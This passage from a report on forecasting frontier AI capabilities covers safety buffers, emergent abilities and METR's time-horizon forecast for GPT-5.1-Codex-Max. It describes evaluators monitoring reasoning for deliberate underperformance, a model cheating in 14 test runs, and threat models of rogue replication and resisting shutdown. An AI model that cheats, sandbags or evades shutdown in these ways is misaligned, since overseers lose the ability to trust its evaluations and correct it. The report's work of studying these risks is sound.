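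*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation, gives an even higher estimate. It measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. Followers have the advantage of training on stronger models' outputs, so the figure is weak evidence about progress at a frontier company. It matters more for a safety case that relies on dangerous capabilities being too expensive for small groups to reproduce.

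The 10x guess already includes post-training, so a developer that adopts it should reduce P when using the table to avoid counting some gains twice. Multiplying the two growth rates also assumes they are independent, which may be wrong. The Epoch AI newsletter describes experiments in which the transformer, the design behind current language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at a small scale and 26 times less at a scale thirty times larger. If that pattern holds for frontier models, a company that scales up unusually fast will also see unusually large efficiency gains. The experiments used far less compute than frontier models do, so this is only a reason for caution.

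### What a record without jumps proves

The sizing model assumes that growth continues at roughly the rate the developer chose. A developer might defend this by noting that none of its earlier models jumped ahead of the forecast. That record is some evidence for the assumption, and statisticians have a simple way to measure its strength.

Suppose a developer has built twenty generations of models and none has jumped. If each generation had the same independent chance p of a jump, the chance of seeing none in twenty would be (1 − p)^20, which is about 5% when p is 14%. So after twenty smooth generations, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance that the next one will jump is about 14%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 smooth generations, or about 75 years of releases at four a year.

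Littlewood and Strigini (1993) give a less pessimistic calculation in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked how much to trust a new program because the method used to develop it had always worked before. Someone who starts with no opinion about the method and sees it succeed n times in n attempts should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After twenty generations without a jump, this probability is 21/22, so the chance of a jump in the next generation is 4.5%.

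The 4.5% figure is a best guess, while 14% is the highest chance consistent with the record at the usual confidence level. A safety case needs to use the 14% because the developer may have been lucky.

Littlewood and Strigini also give a version based on time. If a system has run for a period without failing and the observer had no prior opinion, it has a 50% chance of running at least that long again. Ten smooth years would give a 95% chance of another smooth six months, nearly the same as the result for twenty smooth generations at two a year.

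These formulas were developed to show how little testing can prove. Regulators wanted catastrophic failures in airliners to be rarer than one in a billion hours of flight, and an observer with no other evidence would need a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of a billion more. To believe in such reliability after a feasible amount of testing, people must already have believed in it, and that prior belief needs a scientific basis. A forecast about AI doesn't need to be nearly that reliable, but a record of smooth progress still can't support much confidence on its own. Most of the confidence has to come from an explanation of why progress has been smooth.

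Both calculations also require the generations to be comparable. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish small-sample error from the possibility that the new product comes from a different population. They wrote that nobody had a convincing measure of how similar two software projects were, and asked whether a system that lands an aircraft automatically is similar to one that passes the pilot's commands to the wings. An AI developer has the same problem if the first eighteen of its twenty generations improved mainly through larger training runs and the last two mainly through reinforcement learning, because only those two might be comparable to the next one.

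### Extending confidence a little at a time

Engineers who cannot prove a system safe for its whole life sometimes prove it safe for a shorter period. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this might work for aircraft. A manufacturer may have only about a thousand test flights, far too few to predict the safety of the tens of millions that a successful model will make. But the regulator first needs confidence only in, say, six months of operation by a small fleet. If there are no failures in that time, the record is evidence for the next six months, with more aircraft flying.

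Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, use the example of self-driving cars. A developer would need 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its cars are no more deadly than the average American driver. They instead calculate a "confidence horizon" for each step, the amount of future operation for which the chance of a mishap stays below a chosen limit.

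The calculation uses the amount of operation so far without mishaps and the prior probability that the system has no dangerous faults, and assumes the worst case for everything else. To be 95% confident that a future period as long as the past one will also be free of mishaps, an assessor needs a prior probability of 82%. The required prior falls to 50% for a period a fifth as long and to about 7% for one 4% as long.

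The method applies to capability forecasts if a jump in capability counts as the mishap. After ten smooth years, a developer that wants 95% confidence in the next five months needs only a small prior probability that its methods cannot produce jumps. The company in the running example wants to forecast five months from only nine months of scores. For the same 95% confidence, it would have to be about 74% sure, before looking at those scores, that a jump was impossible. That belief would have to come from other evidence, and it would be hard to justify when the company plans to add a new scaffold.

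Ten smooth years may be weaker evidence than they seem. Bishop and colleagues measure the past in vehicle-months, and if a manufacturer adds cars at a constant rate, a horizon of five times the past in vehicle-months is only about 1.45 times the past in calendar time. AI training compute grows much faster than such a fleet. If it doubles every 5.2 months, as Epoch AI estimates for frontier models, the next 5.2 months will use about as much compute as the entire past. If the chance of a jump depends on compute spent rather than on time, a forecast for those 5.2 months covers a future as large as the record, and the necessary prior belief rises to 82%. Nobody knows whether the chance depends on compute, but a developer that counts its record in years assumes that it doesn't.

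The method's assumptions are a bigger problem than its arithmetic. Bishop and colleagues assume that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. If something does change, the old record still helps as long as the developer can show that the change did not make the system less safe. Makers of self-driving cars can aim for this because they update their software partly to make it safer. AI developers update their models to make them more capable, and in an inability argument added capability reduces safety, so they cannot justify using the old record this way.

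Old evidence loses value when the context changes, even under favourable conditions. In a numerical example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a self-driving car moves to a new environment with fewer hazardous situations. With 200 safe runs in the new environment and none in the old, confidence in the car is 84.4%. Another 1,000 safe runs in the old environment raise it only to 89.9%. Further safe runs in the new environment help more. For an AI developer, this favours testing the new version with its new tools over adding another year of old scores to the trend.

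### Objections to using buffers

Critics object that a safety buffer means little if nobody knows where the danger starts. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that capability thresholds can be fairly abstract. For example, a threshold for helping an amateur build a biological weapon must specify which weapons count and how much help is "meaningful". *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that experts settle such questions when they design the test and not reopen them once the results are in.

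Advance agreement prevents a company from changing the danger threshold after a bad result, but the experts may still be wrong. A developer can allow for that by measuring the buffer to the lowest level that any credible expert considers dangerous. Suppose experts in the running example put the danger anywhere between 20 and 80 hours. The lowest estimate is 2.5 times the March score of 8 hours, and the trend covers that in about four months. The March result would then expire in July, before the August product came out. The company has no evidence that the danger starts at 40 hours instead of 20, though it may find this rule too strict.

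Regular testing also gives some protection wherever the trigger lies, because a developer that tests at every 4x increase in effective compute will be at most 4x past the trigger when it finds out. This works only if the developer keeps to the schedule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company a score of 10% for evaluation frequency because the company's framework mentions a safety buffer without defining it, and because some of its tests are run only after it notices that a model has improved. By the time a company notices an improvement, the model may already be too capable for the company's safeguards.

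A more technical complaint is that effective compute no longer measures the right thing. The term made sense when developers improved models mainly through larger training runs. Reinforcement learning late in training can improve a model greatly while using a different kind of computation, and outsiders have too little data to estimate its trend. Effective compute can also give absurd growth rates. According to the Epoch AI newsletter, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency kept improving at that rate, it would grow more than 200 million-fold (5^12) in a year.

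Extra spending when a model is used is even harder to include in a buffer, because the model's training compute does not change when a user lets it work for longer. Prices are a better guide here. *The Price of Progress* estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5x to 10x a year. At that rate, a result that costs an attacker $1,000 in March would cost about $380 to $510 in August. Part of this fall comes from newer, more efficient models, so the cost of running the March model itself probably falls more slowly.

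Developers can instead measure the buffer in another unit. According to Google DeepMind's paper, buffers of "some n-months in human time" are also in use. Months are easy to understand and apply to any kind of progress, but they protect less when progress speeds up. A six-month buffer set when effective compute grew 15x a year covers growth by a factor of about 3.9. If growth rises to 50x a year, effective compute grows by that factor in about four months. Using scores on the dangerous tasks themselves avoids both problems, provided that testers raise the budget until scores stop improving. Developers still need to estimate inputs for planning, because they cannot test a model that does not exist yet.

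Littlewood and Strigini's work on software gives a deeper reason to doubt the comparison with safety margins. They point out that a margin works for a bridge because engineers know which load will break it and because slightly more load does slightly more damage. They argued that software usually has neither property, since it fails because of a particular combination of events rather than too much load. Effective compute is an attempt to give AI models a measurable load, but whether models change gradually as it increases is an empirical question.

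Finally, a buffer may only move the hard decision earlier. When a model crosses the trigger, the company must choose between stopping and continuing, just as it would at the danger level. Buffers are usually defended on the grounds that deciding early lets the company stop before anyone is in danger, but this depends on the company being willing to stop. Anthropic's 2023 policy could allow only 55 days for a response because the company promised to pause training if safeguards were not ready. A developer that will not pause needs a buffer that covers the whole time it takes to build the safeguards. If that is a year, the response alone requires a factor of 15, and a 4x testing interval raises the buffer to 60x before any allowance for tools or error.

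Decisions below the trigger are difficult too. Suppose a company believes there is a 10% chance that the next 4x will take its model past the danger level. If it accepts the same risk at each of four steps, the chance that it has passed that level by the end is about 34%. At 15x a year, four steps take about two years. In 2023, Anthropic planned to write internal forecasts of this kind before each training run, including the probability of reaching its next safety level, but said they were "not hard commitments". Before it has a nearly finished model to release, a developer could instead decide what probability would make it stop or test sooner.

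## Whether capability grows smoothly enough to forecast

A buffer measured in effective compute works only if a little more compute brings just a little more ability. The error a model makes in its main training run falls almost this smoothly as compute grows. A safety case depends instead on particular skills, and researchers have argued since 2022 about whether skills such as adding numbers or breaking into a computer also improve smoothly.

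### Scaling laws

A language model trains by predicting the next token of a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. On each token the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A scaling law is a formula for how the average loss falls as developers add parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), training data and computation. In a simple form,

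L(N) = (N/c)^α

where N is the number of parameters, c is a constant and α is a negative number. If α were −0.1, every tenfold increase in N would cut the loss by about 21%, whatever size the developer started from.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, reported that scaling laws fit the data over several orders of magnitude with only tiny deviations, provided that developers scale up model size, training data and compute together. Before paying for a larger training run, an AI company can therefore estimate how far it will lower the loss. The paper warned, however, that the company cannot predict which skills the larger model will have. It compared general performance to a seasonal average and a specific skill to the weather on one day.

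The comparison fits because the loss is an average over an enormous mixture of text. Suppose one token in every 100,000 requires three-digit addition, and a model's loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0.1 as it learns to add. The average loss then falls by about 0.00005, too little to notice on a chart.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, describes a real case of abrupt learning. Early in training, a model that reads "A B C A B" makes no use of the first "A B" when it predicts the next letter. Then, over a short stretch of training, it develops components called induction heads, which look back to the earlier passage and copy what followed. The model suddenly becomes much better at using earlier text, but the overall loss curve has only a small bump. One theory is that models learn many separate skills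 abruptly, but at different times because some are more common in the data than others, so the loss, which adds them all up, falls smoothly.

### Emergent abilities

Ganguli and colleagues gave addition as one example of an abrupt change in capability. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit sums right less than 1% of the time. A version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. Anyone who extrapolated from the smaller versions would have expected the full model to do far worse.

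*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) gave the usual definition of an emergent ability, which is one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper collected dozens of examples, including Word in Context, a test of word meanings. GPT-3 did no better than chance on this test, and GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's design might be to blame. Google's PaLM, which has the same general design, later beat chance after a roughly tenfold increase in training computation.

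Some enhancements were emergent too. Asking a model to reason step by step beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10^23 operations or more. Training on written instructions made models worse at 7 × 10^21 operations and better at 10^23. This is a problem for any buffer that multiplies an allowance for growth by a separate allowance for enhancements, because a technique that doesn't help today's model may help the next one.

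Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring methods caused part of the effect. An exact-match score gives no credit for a nearly right answer, so it can hide gradual improvement. On six of the tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even in small models whose scores stayed near chance. They thought scoring methods were at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks and they could not predict from the improving loss at what scale the score would jump.

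Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), made a much stronger case that apparent jumps in capability come from how answers are scored. If a model gets each token right with probability p, the chance that it gets a whole answer of L tokens right is about p^L. This assumes that errors are independent, which they admit is false, but the result closely resembles the published jumps. When they rescored the GPT-3 family's answers to arithmetic problems by counting wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the jumps disappeared. They also tested the models on more problems and found that small models scored above chance, which earlier tests had too few problems to detect.

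They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the abilities that researchers had labelled emergent there appeared under just two scoring rules, both of which mark an answer as either right or wrong. Finally, they produced jumps in image-processing models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict pass mark.

### A task with ten steps

The same arithmetic applies to any task in which every step has to succeed. The table assumes ten equally hard, independent steps.

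| Chance of success at each step | Average number of steps right | Chance of completing the task | Chance of completing it at least once in ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7 | 3% | 25% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% | 68% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 35% | 99% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% | Almost 100% |

Two testers can measure the same model correctly and record different patterns of growth. When its success rate on each step of a ten-step task rises from 0.7 to 0.9, a tester who grades each step records a steady improvement from an average of 7 correct steps to 9, while a tester who checks only whether the model finished records a jump from about 3% to 35%.

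The right metric for a safety case depends on how the harm occurs. Someone who gets only nine of the ten steps in making a pathogen right has no pathogen, so the danger follows the third column, or the fourth if the person can keep trying. Changing the metric makes the curve look smoother but doesn't slow the rise in danger. This is consistent with Schaeffer and colleagues, who wrote that their paper should not be read as saying that language models cannot display emergent abilities, and that the best metric arguably depends on what people care about.

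Their argument still helps forecasters, who can extrapolate the smooth per-step success rate and calculate the whole-task rate from it. But the calculation magnifies errors. A forecast of 0.85 per step implies a 20% chance of completing a ten-step task, and if the forecast is off by up to 0.05 either way, the chance could be anywhere from 11% to 35%. The steps in a real attack also differ in difficulty. If one is far harder than the rest, the model's success on that step largely determines whether it completes the attack, and an average over all ten would be misleading. An attacker who can do the hard step personally needs the model only for the others, so the model becomes dangerous before it can complete the attack alone.

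Short tests can also miss a capability. A model with a 3% chance of completing each exercise would fail every one in a thirty-exercise test about 40% of the time, and testers could easily conclude that it lacked the ability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, recommends replacing pass-or-fail scores with continuous ones where possible, varying the prompts, and looking for changes inside the model that come before the visible jump in performance.

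### Jumps that remain under better metrics

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) rejects the claim that emergent abilities "evaporate" when researchers change the metric. It points to tasks such as modular arithmetic and translation from phonetic symbols, where progress still looks discontinuous.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offered an explanation that doesn't fully fit either side. Training starts from random numbers set by a "seed", so two runs with the same data and settings but different seeds produce different models. Researchers usually train one model at each size. Zhao and colleagues trained small models from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, those that had learned to add longer numbers and those that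 had not. The most common score jumped sharply as size increased, while the average score and the share of successful models mostly rose gradually.

The models still fell into two groups, those that had learned the skill and those that had not, when exact-match scoring was replaced with a continuous measure, the model's largest loss on any single token. So the jumps were real for individual models, but greater size only made a model more likely to have learned the skill. No model below a certain size learned it, and that minimum was well below the size at which most seeds succeeded.

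Training many large models from scratch would have cost too much, so researchers approximated it with open Qwen2.5 models. They reset the final layers of a 0.5-billion-parameter model 80 times with different random seeds, then trained each copy further on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, one group of copies scored near zero because they had not learned the answer format, while another scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model all did about as well as guessing or better.

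If dangerous skills behave this way, the absence of a skill from past models is weaker evidence about the next model than it looks. Suppose the chance of learning a skill is 5% for a company's first model, 10% for its second, 20% for its third and 40% for its fourth. There is a 68% chance that none of the first three learns the skill. The company would then probably conclude that its models were far from learning it, just before training one with a 40% chance of doing so.

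It is unclear how often this happens in frontier models. Resetting a few layers is a rough substitute for training from scratch, and the Qwen result concerned an answer format more than a difficult skill. Barez and colleagues cite a comparison of complete training runs with different seeds, in which capabilities generally emerged at similar stages, although some runs differed substantially.

Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps in capability but not all of them. Researchers have found sharp changes in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal structure. It is still unclear which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model.

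In some experiments, the components that support a skill formed before the model could use the skill, so a developer who monitored them might learn of a skill before any behavioural test detected it. But in nearly all of this work, researchers first identified the components in a finished model and then searched for them in checkpoints saved earlier in training. A developer cannot do this for a skill that no model has yet shown.

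### Methods for forecasting particular skills

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) forecast skills using about 100 public models instead of training their own. They found that a small number of underlying capability scores accounted for performance on many tests, and that model families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned training computation into those scores. As these scores rose, several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth S-shaped curve that could be predicted from small models. They also predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, on tasks that require many steps, from its results on simpler tests.

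This method can't predict much about a model family without test results from that family. Predictions based on computation also leave out algorithmic advances between families, so they tend to underestimate capability, which is the dangerous kind of error for a safety case.

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) addressed the harder case in which current models do no better than chance. Fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in smaller models than it otherwise would. The researchers measured how this effect varied with the amount of fine-tuning data, and used the pattern to estimate when the ability would appear with little fine-tuning. On four standard tests, they could in some cases accurately predict whether models trained with up to 4x more compute would have the ability. Anthropic's first policy also allowed a fourfold increase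 between tests, but it counted algorithmic improvements as well as compute.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) made the most direct attempt to forecast agents' abilities in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, a project involving the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They compared six methods on 38 models and six tests. Each method started from either training computation or release date. Some predicted the test score directly, while others first predicted a general measure of ability, either a statistical summary of scores on many tests or a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. They checked the methods by fitting them to older models and predicting the scores of newer frontier ones. The table gives the typical error in percentage points.

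| Route to the forecast | Starting from training computation | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the summary of many tests | 10.5 | 8.2 |

An error of 9.5 points is good enough for planning but large for a safety case. If a company had to keep a model below 50% on a test, and this method forecast 42%, the chance of exceeding the limit would be about one in five, assuming normally distributed errors. Some of the checks also looked only about two months ahead, so they provide little evidence about longer forecasts.

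Pimpale and colleagues chose to predict Chatbot Arena ratings from release dates, then benchmark scores from those ratings, because the data were public for nearly every frontier model. In early 2025 they forecast scores for January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, they expected 87% with the best scaffolds and 54% with a simple one. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, they expected 66% and 55%, respectively. They expected 0.73 on RE-Bench, which covers AI research engineering and on which human experts score 1.

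By 2026 the SWE-bench forecast had become hard to judge. In February, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the test's 500. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* and Epoch AI's page on the test. A model that solved every sound problem and failed all the flawed ones would score about 84%, which is below the forecast. The forecasting curve had assumed that scores could reach 100%. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which would push scores up. A score near 87% would therefore not prove the forecast right, nor would a lower score prove that ability had grown more slowly than expected.

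Pimpale and colleagues had worried more that their forecasts would be too slow, because they fitted most of their curves to models that had improved through larger training runs, just as OpenAI's o1 was introducing models that improve by reasoning for longer. They expected agents to match the experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. A safety case has to use the early end of that range, which was only about six months after they published.

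*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, addresses a different gap between testing and deployment, the number of requests. If a harmful response occurs once in 100,000 requests, a test with 1,000 requests has about a 1% chance of finding it, but a product that handles a million requests will produce about ten. The method estimates the probability that each request will trigger the behaviour. The highest probabilities in a sample rise predictably as the sample grows, so developers can estimate how likely the riskiest request in a much larger set is to produce the behaviour. The forecasts worked for sets up to 1,000 times larger, for behaviours that included helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and seeking power. The method applies to one model in fixed conditions, so a company could use it to forecast the effect of gaining customers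 but would have to repeat the tests after giving the model a browser.

### A steady index and a test that filled up

Combining many tests gives the best evidence that overall capability is forecastable. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this by putting benchmark results on one scale. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The last gain equals about 16 points a year, close to Epoch AI's estimates of 14 and 15 for the recent trend.

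Even this trend has changed slope once. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimated that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. A developer who extrapolated the old slope from that date would have seen more than eleven months of expected progress in six months. A buffer that allowed for progress at twice the past rate would have covered the change, but one that allowed only for the usual scatter around the trend line might not have.

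Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's math benchmark, moved very differently over the same period. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Between those dates, Epoch AI corrected the problems and cut their number to 43, so the two scores are not exactly comparable. An S-shaped curve through them would rise from 10% to 90% in about nine months.

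During those fourteen months the index gained points at roughly its normal rate. It is steadier for the same reason that the loss is steady, which is that a change in one part makes little difference to an average over many. But companies measure a dangerous capability with a single test, or at most a handful, so the index can't reliably predict a model's hacking score.

### Whether evaluations can forecast at all

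Barnett and Thiergart argued in *Declare and Justify* that developers should publish the assumptions behind their tests. They took a harder line in a companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), arguing that evaluations cannot reliably forecast the specific capabilities of future models. In their view, more thorough testing will not fix this within the current approach, which judges a model by its observed behaviour.

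As in the earlier paper, they worry that the warning sign and the dangerous ability may appear together. They add that the dangerous ability may come first, and that a breakthrough may raise both abilities at once. A minor breakthrough would be enough, such as a better way of eliciting what models can already do.

A safety case only has to show that a few listed skills will stay below a limit until the next test, not predict everything a future model will be able to do. The results of Ruan and colleagues and of Snell and colleagues suggest that this is sometimes possible even for skills that appear abruptly. The developer can also test the finished model before releasing it. Barnett and Thiergart accept that sufficiently thorough tests at that point could detect a sudden new ability in time to prevent people from misusing it, provided that nobody has stolen the model. They think this does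 not work for a model that might act against its developer's wishes, because training it and using it inside the company may already be dangerous.

The reply is weaker than it appears, because the successful forecasts mostly concerned skills that larger models had already shown. Snell and colleagues chose tests on which researchers knew the ability would emerge. Researchers can't choose tests that way for a dangerous skill that no model has yet.

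Barnett and Thiergart also give an example of capability changing after release. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of buffer overflows, a type of software vulnerability. With a new scaffold from Google's Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. If the August tools in the running example have a similar effect, no scaling law would have predicted it.

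## METR's six-month forecast and what followed

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model, is probably the fullest published attempt to use a trend to argue that future models will be safe. METR's *Evaluation reports* dates it to 19 November 2025. METR measured the length of the tasks the model could complete, projected that figure about six months ahead, and concluded that OpenAI's next models would pose little risk if the trend held. Those six months have passed, so the forecast can be compared with the models that followed.

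### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model would complete half the time, whereas AISI's hacking figures used an 80% success rate. The time horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the model runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they can do.

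The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt them and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Where it has no reliable times, it relies on estimates. Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On the same curve, the 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.8.

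On tasks of roughly 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help mainly with the last group, so a 50% success rate does not mean that a model will eventually succeed at any task if it keeps trying.

METR also warns against reading the horizon as a share of anyone's job. The tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and the people timed on them had no background on the project. A two-hour task is therefore closer to what a new hire could do in two hours than to what an experienced employee could.

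### The GPT-5 report

METR had tried a simpler version of the argument on GPT-5, in a report dated 7 August 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), that evaluation used two new methods. An AI monitor read GPT-5's reasoning to check whether the model was underperforming on purpose, and OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" of questions about things METR could not see directly.

GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR concluded that further "incremental development" of similar models was unlikely to be dangerous. It defined incremental development as any improvement no larger than the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5, with no important change in the model's design or in what it could access. By the figures METR used at the time, the time horizon rose from 94 minutes for o3 to 138 minutes for GPT-5, a factor of about 1.5.

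In November, METR acknowledged that the definition was circular, because it limited the forecast by how much capability had grown, which was the thing being forecast. A developer could not know that its next model fell outside the August conclusion until it had trained and tested that model. METR said it would in future define such assessments by inputs, such as calendar time or growth in computation. The November report so covers six months of further development, assuming that OpenAI makes no exceptional algorithmic breakthrough or unusually large increase in computation.

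### From 2 hours 42 minutes to 13 hours 25 minutes

METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Before extrapolating, METR checked that the model was on trend. The estimate lay between the predictions of two trends from METR's original research, one with a doubling time of seven months and a more recent one with a doubling time of four months, and within the confidence intervals of both. It was also 18% above GPT-5's result from fifteen weeks earlier. METR's intervals are wide mainly because the results depend on which tasks are used. Since every model faces much the same tasks, comparisons between models are more reliable than the width of the intervals would imply.

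METR then made the forecast with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeating a calculation on many random samples of the data. For each sample, it estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon and the rate at which the horizons of OpenAI's models had grown in recent years, then projected the model's horizon forward at that rate.

It also moved the starting point 60 days earlier, because OpenAI might have had an equally capable model in internal use before the release. In that case, its unreleased models would already be ahead of its public ones. With a four-month doubling time, the extra 60 days of growth raise the forecast by about 41%.

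For each future date, METR took the 97.5th percentile, the value that only 2.5% of the samples exceeded. The result for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times the measured horizon.

Simple projections from 2h42m show how much of that figure comes from the trend alone:

| Doubling time | After six months | After six months plus 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days, close to the seven-month trend | 5.0 hours | 6.1 hours |
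| 120 days, the four-month trend | 7.7 hours | 10.9 hours |
| 89 days, METR's January 2026 estimate for growth since 2024 | 11.1 hours | 17.8 hours |

METR did not have the 89-day estimate in November. Against the two trends that it did have, 13h25m is a cautious figure.

The forecast is less cautious if the true horizon was near the top of the interval. Starting from 5h50m and including the 60 days, the long-run doubling time of 207 days gives about 12 hours at the end of April, and the recent one of 120 days gives about 21. METR wrote that there were many ways to extrapolate and that it believed most of them gave an upper bound below 20 hours. It used 20 hours, not 13h25m, as the ceiling for judging the danger.

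### Why METR judged 20 hours to be safe

METR considered two ways AI systems could become much more dangerous. One was AI research automation, which it defined as AI speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold or otherwise causing a rapid intelligence explosion. The other was rogue replication, in which AI systems acquire and keep the resources they need to run independently of people, and resist attempts to shut them down.

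A model with a 50% horizon of 20 hours would still fail at least half of the tasks that take an expert longer than 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it. METR expected the model's 80% horizon to be about a quarter as long, or 5 hours, so the model would also fail more than a fifth of day-long tasks.

For the first threat, METR argued that a tenfold speed-up would require close to full automation of engineering. Somebody has to review and correct the AI's code, and METR thought this likely takes more than 10% of the time a person would need to write the code, at least in some areas. If it takes 15%, the speed-up on that work cannot exceed 6.7 times, however fast the AI writes. For rogue replication, a model would have to do much more complex work reliably while fraud investigators and police tried to stop it.

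METR added that agents generally do better on benchmarks than in messier conditions. Models that could solve many hour-long programming problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. In a randomised trial with early-2025 tools, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI, though they believed it made them faster.

That last piece of evidence weakened within three months. In its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, METR wrote that newer models seemed to speed developers up materially. It could no longer measure by how much, partly because some developers declined to take part or held back work that they expected AI to accelerate. The earlier evidence had helped show a gap between benchmarks and real work, which was one of METR's reasons for thinking 20 hours safe. A material speed-up is still far from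 a tenfold one, so the conclusion may well have survived.

The 50% horizon also suits METR's two threats better than it would suit the hacking example. An AI system that has to keep itself running, or replace a research team, needs to succeed at nearly everything. But a criminal may need to break into only one power grid, so a model that completes half of all 20-hour attacks would be very useful to them.

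METR considered a time horizon of 20 hours too short to be worrying, but did not say how much longer a worrying one would be. OpenAI, using its own framework, also concluded that the model did not reach its High threshold for AI self-improvement.

### Checks, and what METR took on trust

METR tried several ways of finding out whether 2h42m was too low:

| What METR changed | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
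| Nothing (standard method) | 2h42m |
| Left out seven tasks that it judged faulty | 3h28m |
| Counted runs in which the model cheated as successes | About 3h50m |
| Did both | About 5h15m |
| Used OpenAI's Codex scaffold | Under 1 hour |

The model had cheated in 14 runs, about 4% of those on the longer tasks. METR had marked these runs as failures, which is reasonable if the aim is to measure what a model can do without cheating. When the cheating runs were counted as successes and the faulty tasks were left out, METR's interval ran from 2 hours to 17.4 hours. METR said that this still seemed far from concerning, which is plausible for the model it tested. The result is less reassuring as the starting point for a forecast, because growth from 17.4 hours would pass 20 hours by April even on the slow trend.

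The scaffold comparison was also imperfect because METR could not run the Codex scaffold on exactly the same tasks. METR suspected that OpenAI had designed Codex for a different way of working. A simpler scaffold that condensed long conversations also seemed to do worse than METR's own.

METR allowed up to 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget so far, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. This is a better check than a small fixed limit, but in AISI's later hacking tests, performance kept improving up to 100 million tokens. That suggests the benefit of extra tokens depends on the model and the kind of task.

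METR read 81 transcripts of the model's reasoning and found no sign that it was underperforming on purpose. METR called this evidence weak because it might not have found signs even if the model had been doing so. It also gave the model two projects that would take a person more than 20 hours, a stargazing program and a text-based adventure game. The final model and an earlier checkpoint made ten attempts across the two projects. None fully succeeded, and one partially did.

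METR could not run every check itself, so it again asked OpenAI for assurances:

- OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities.
- Its training had not directly pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning.
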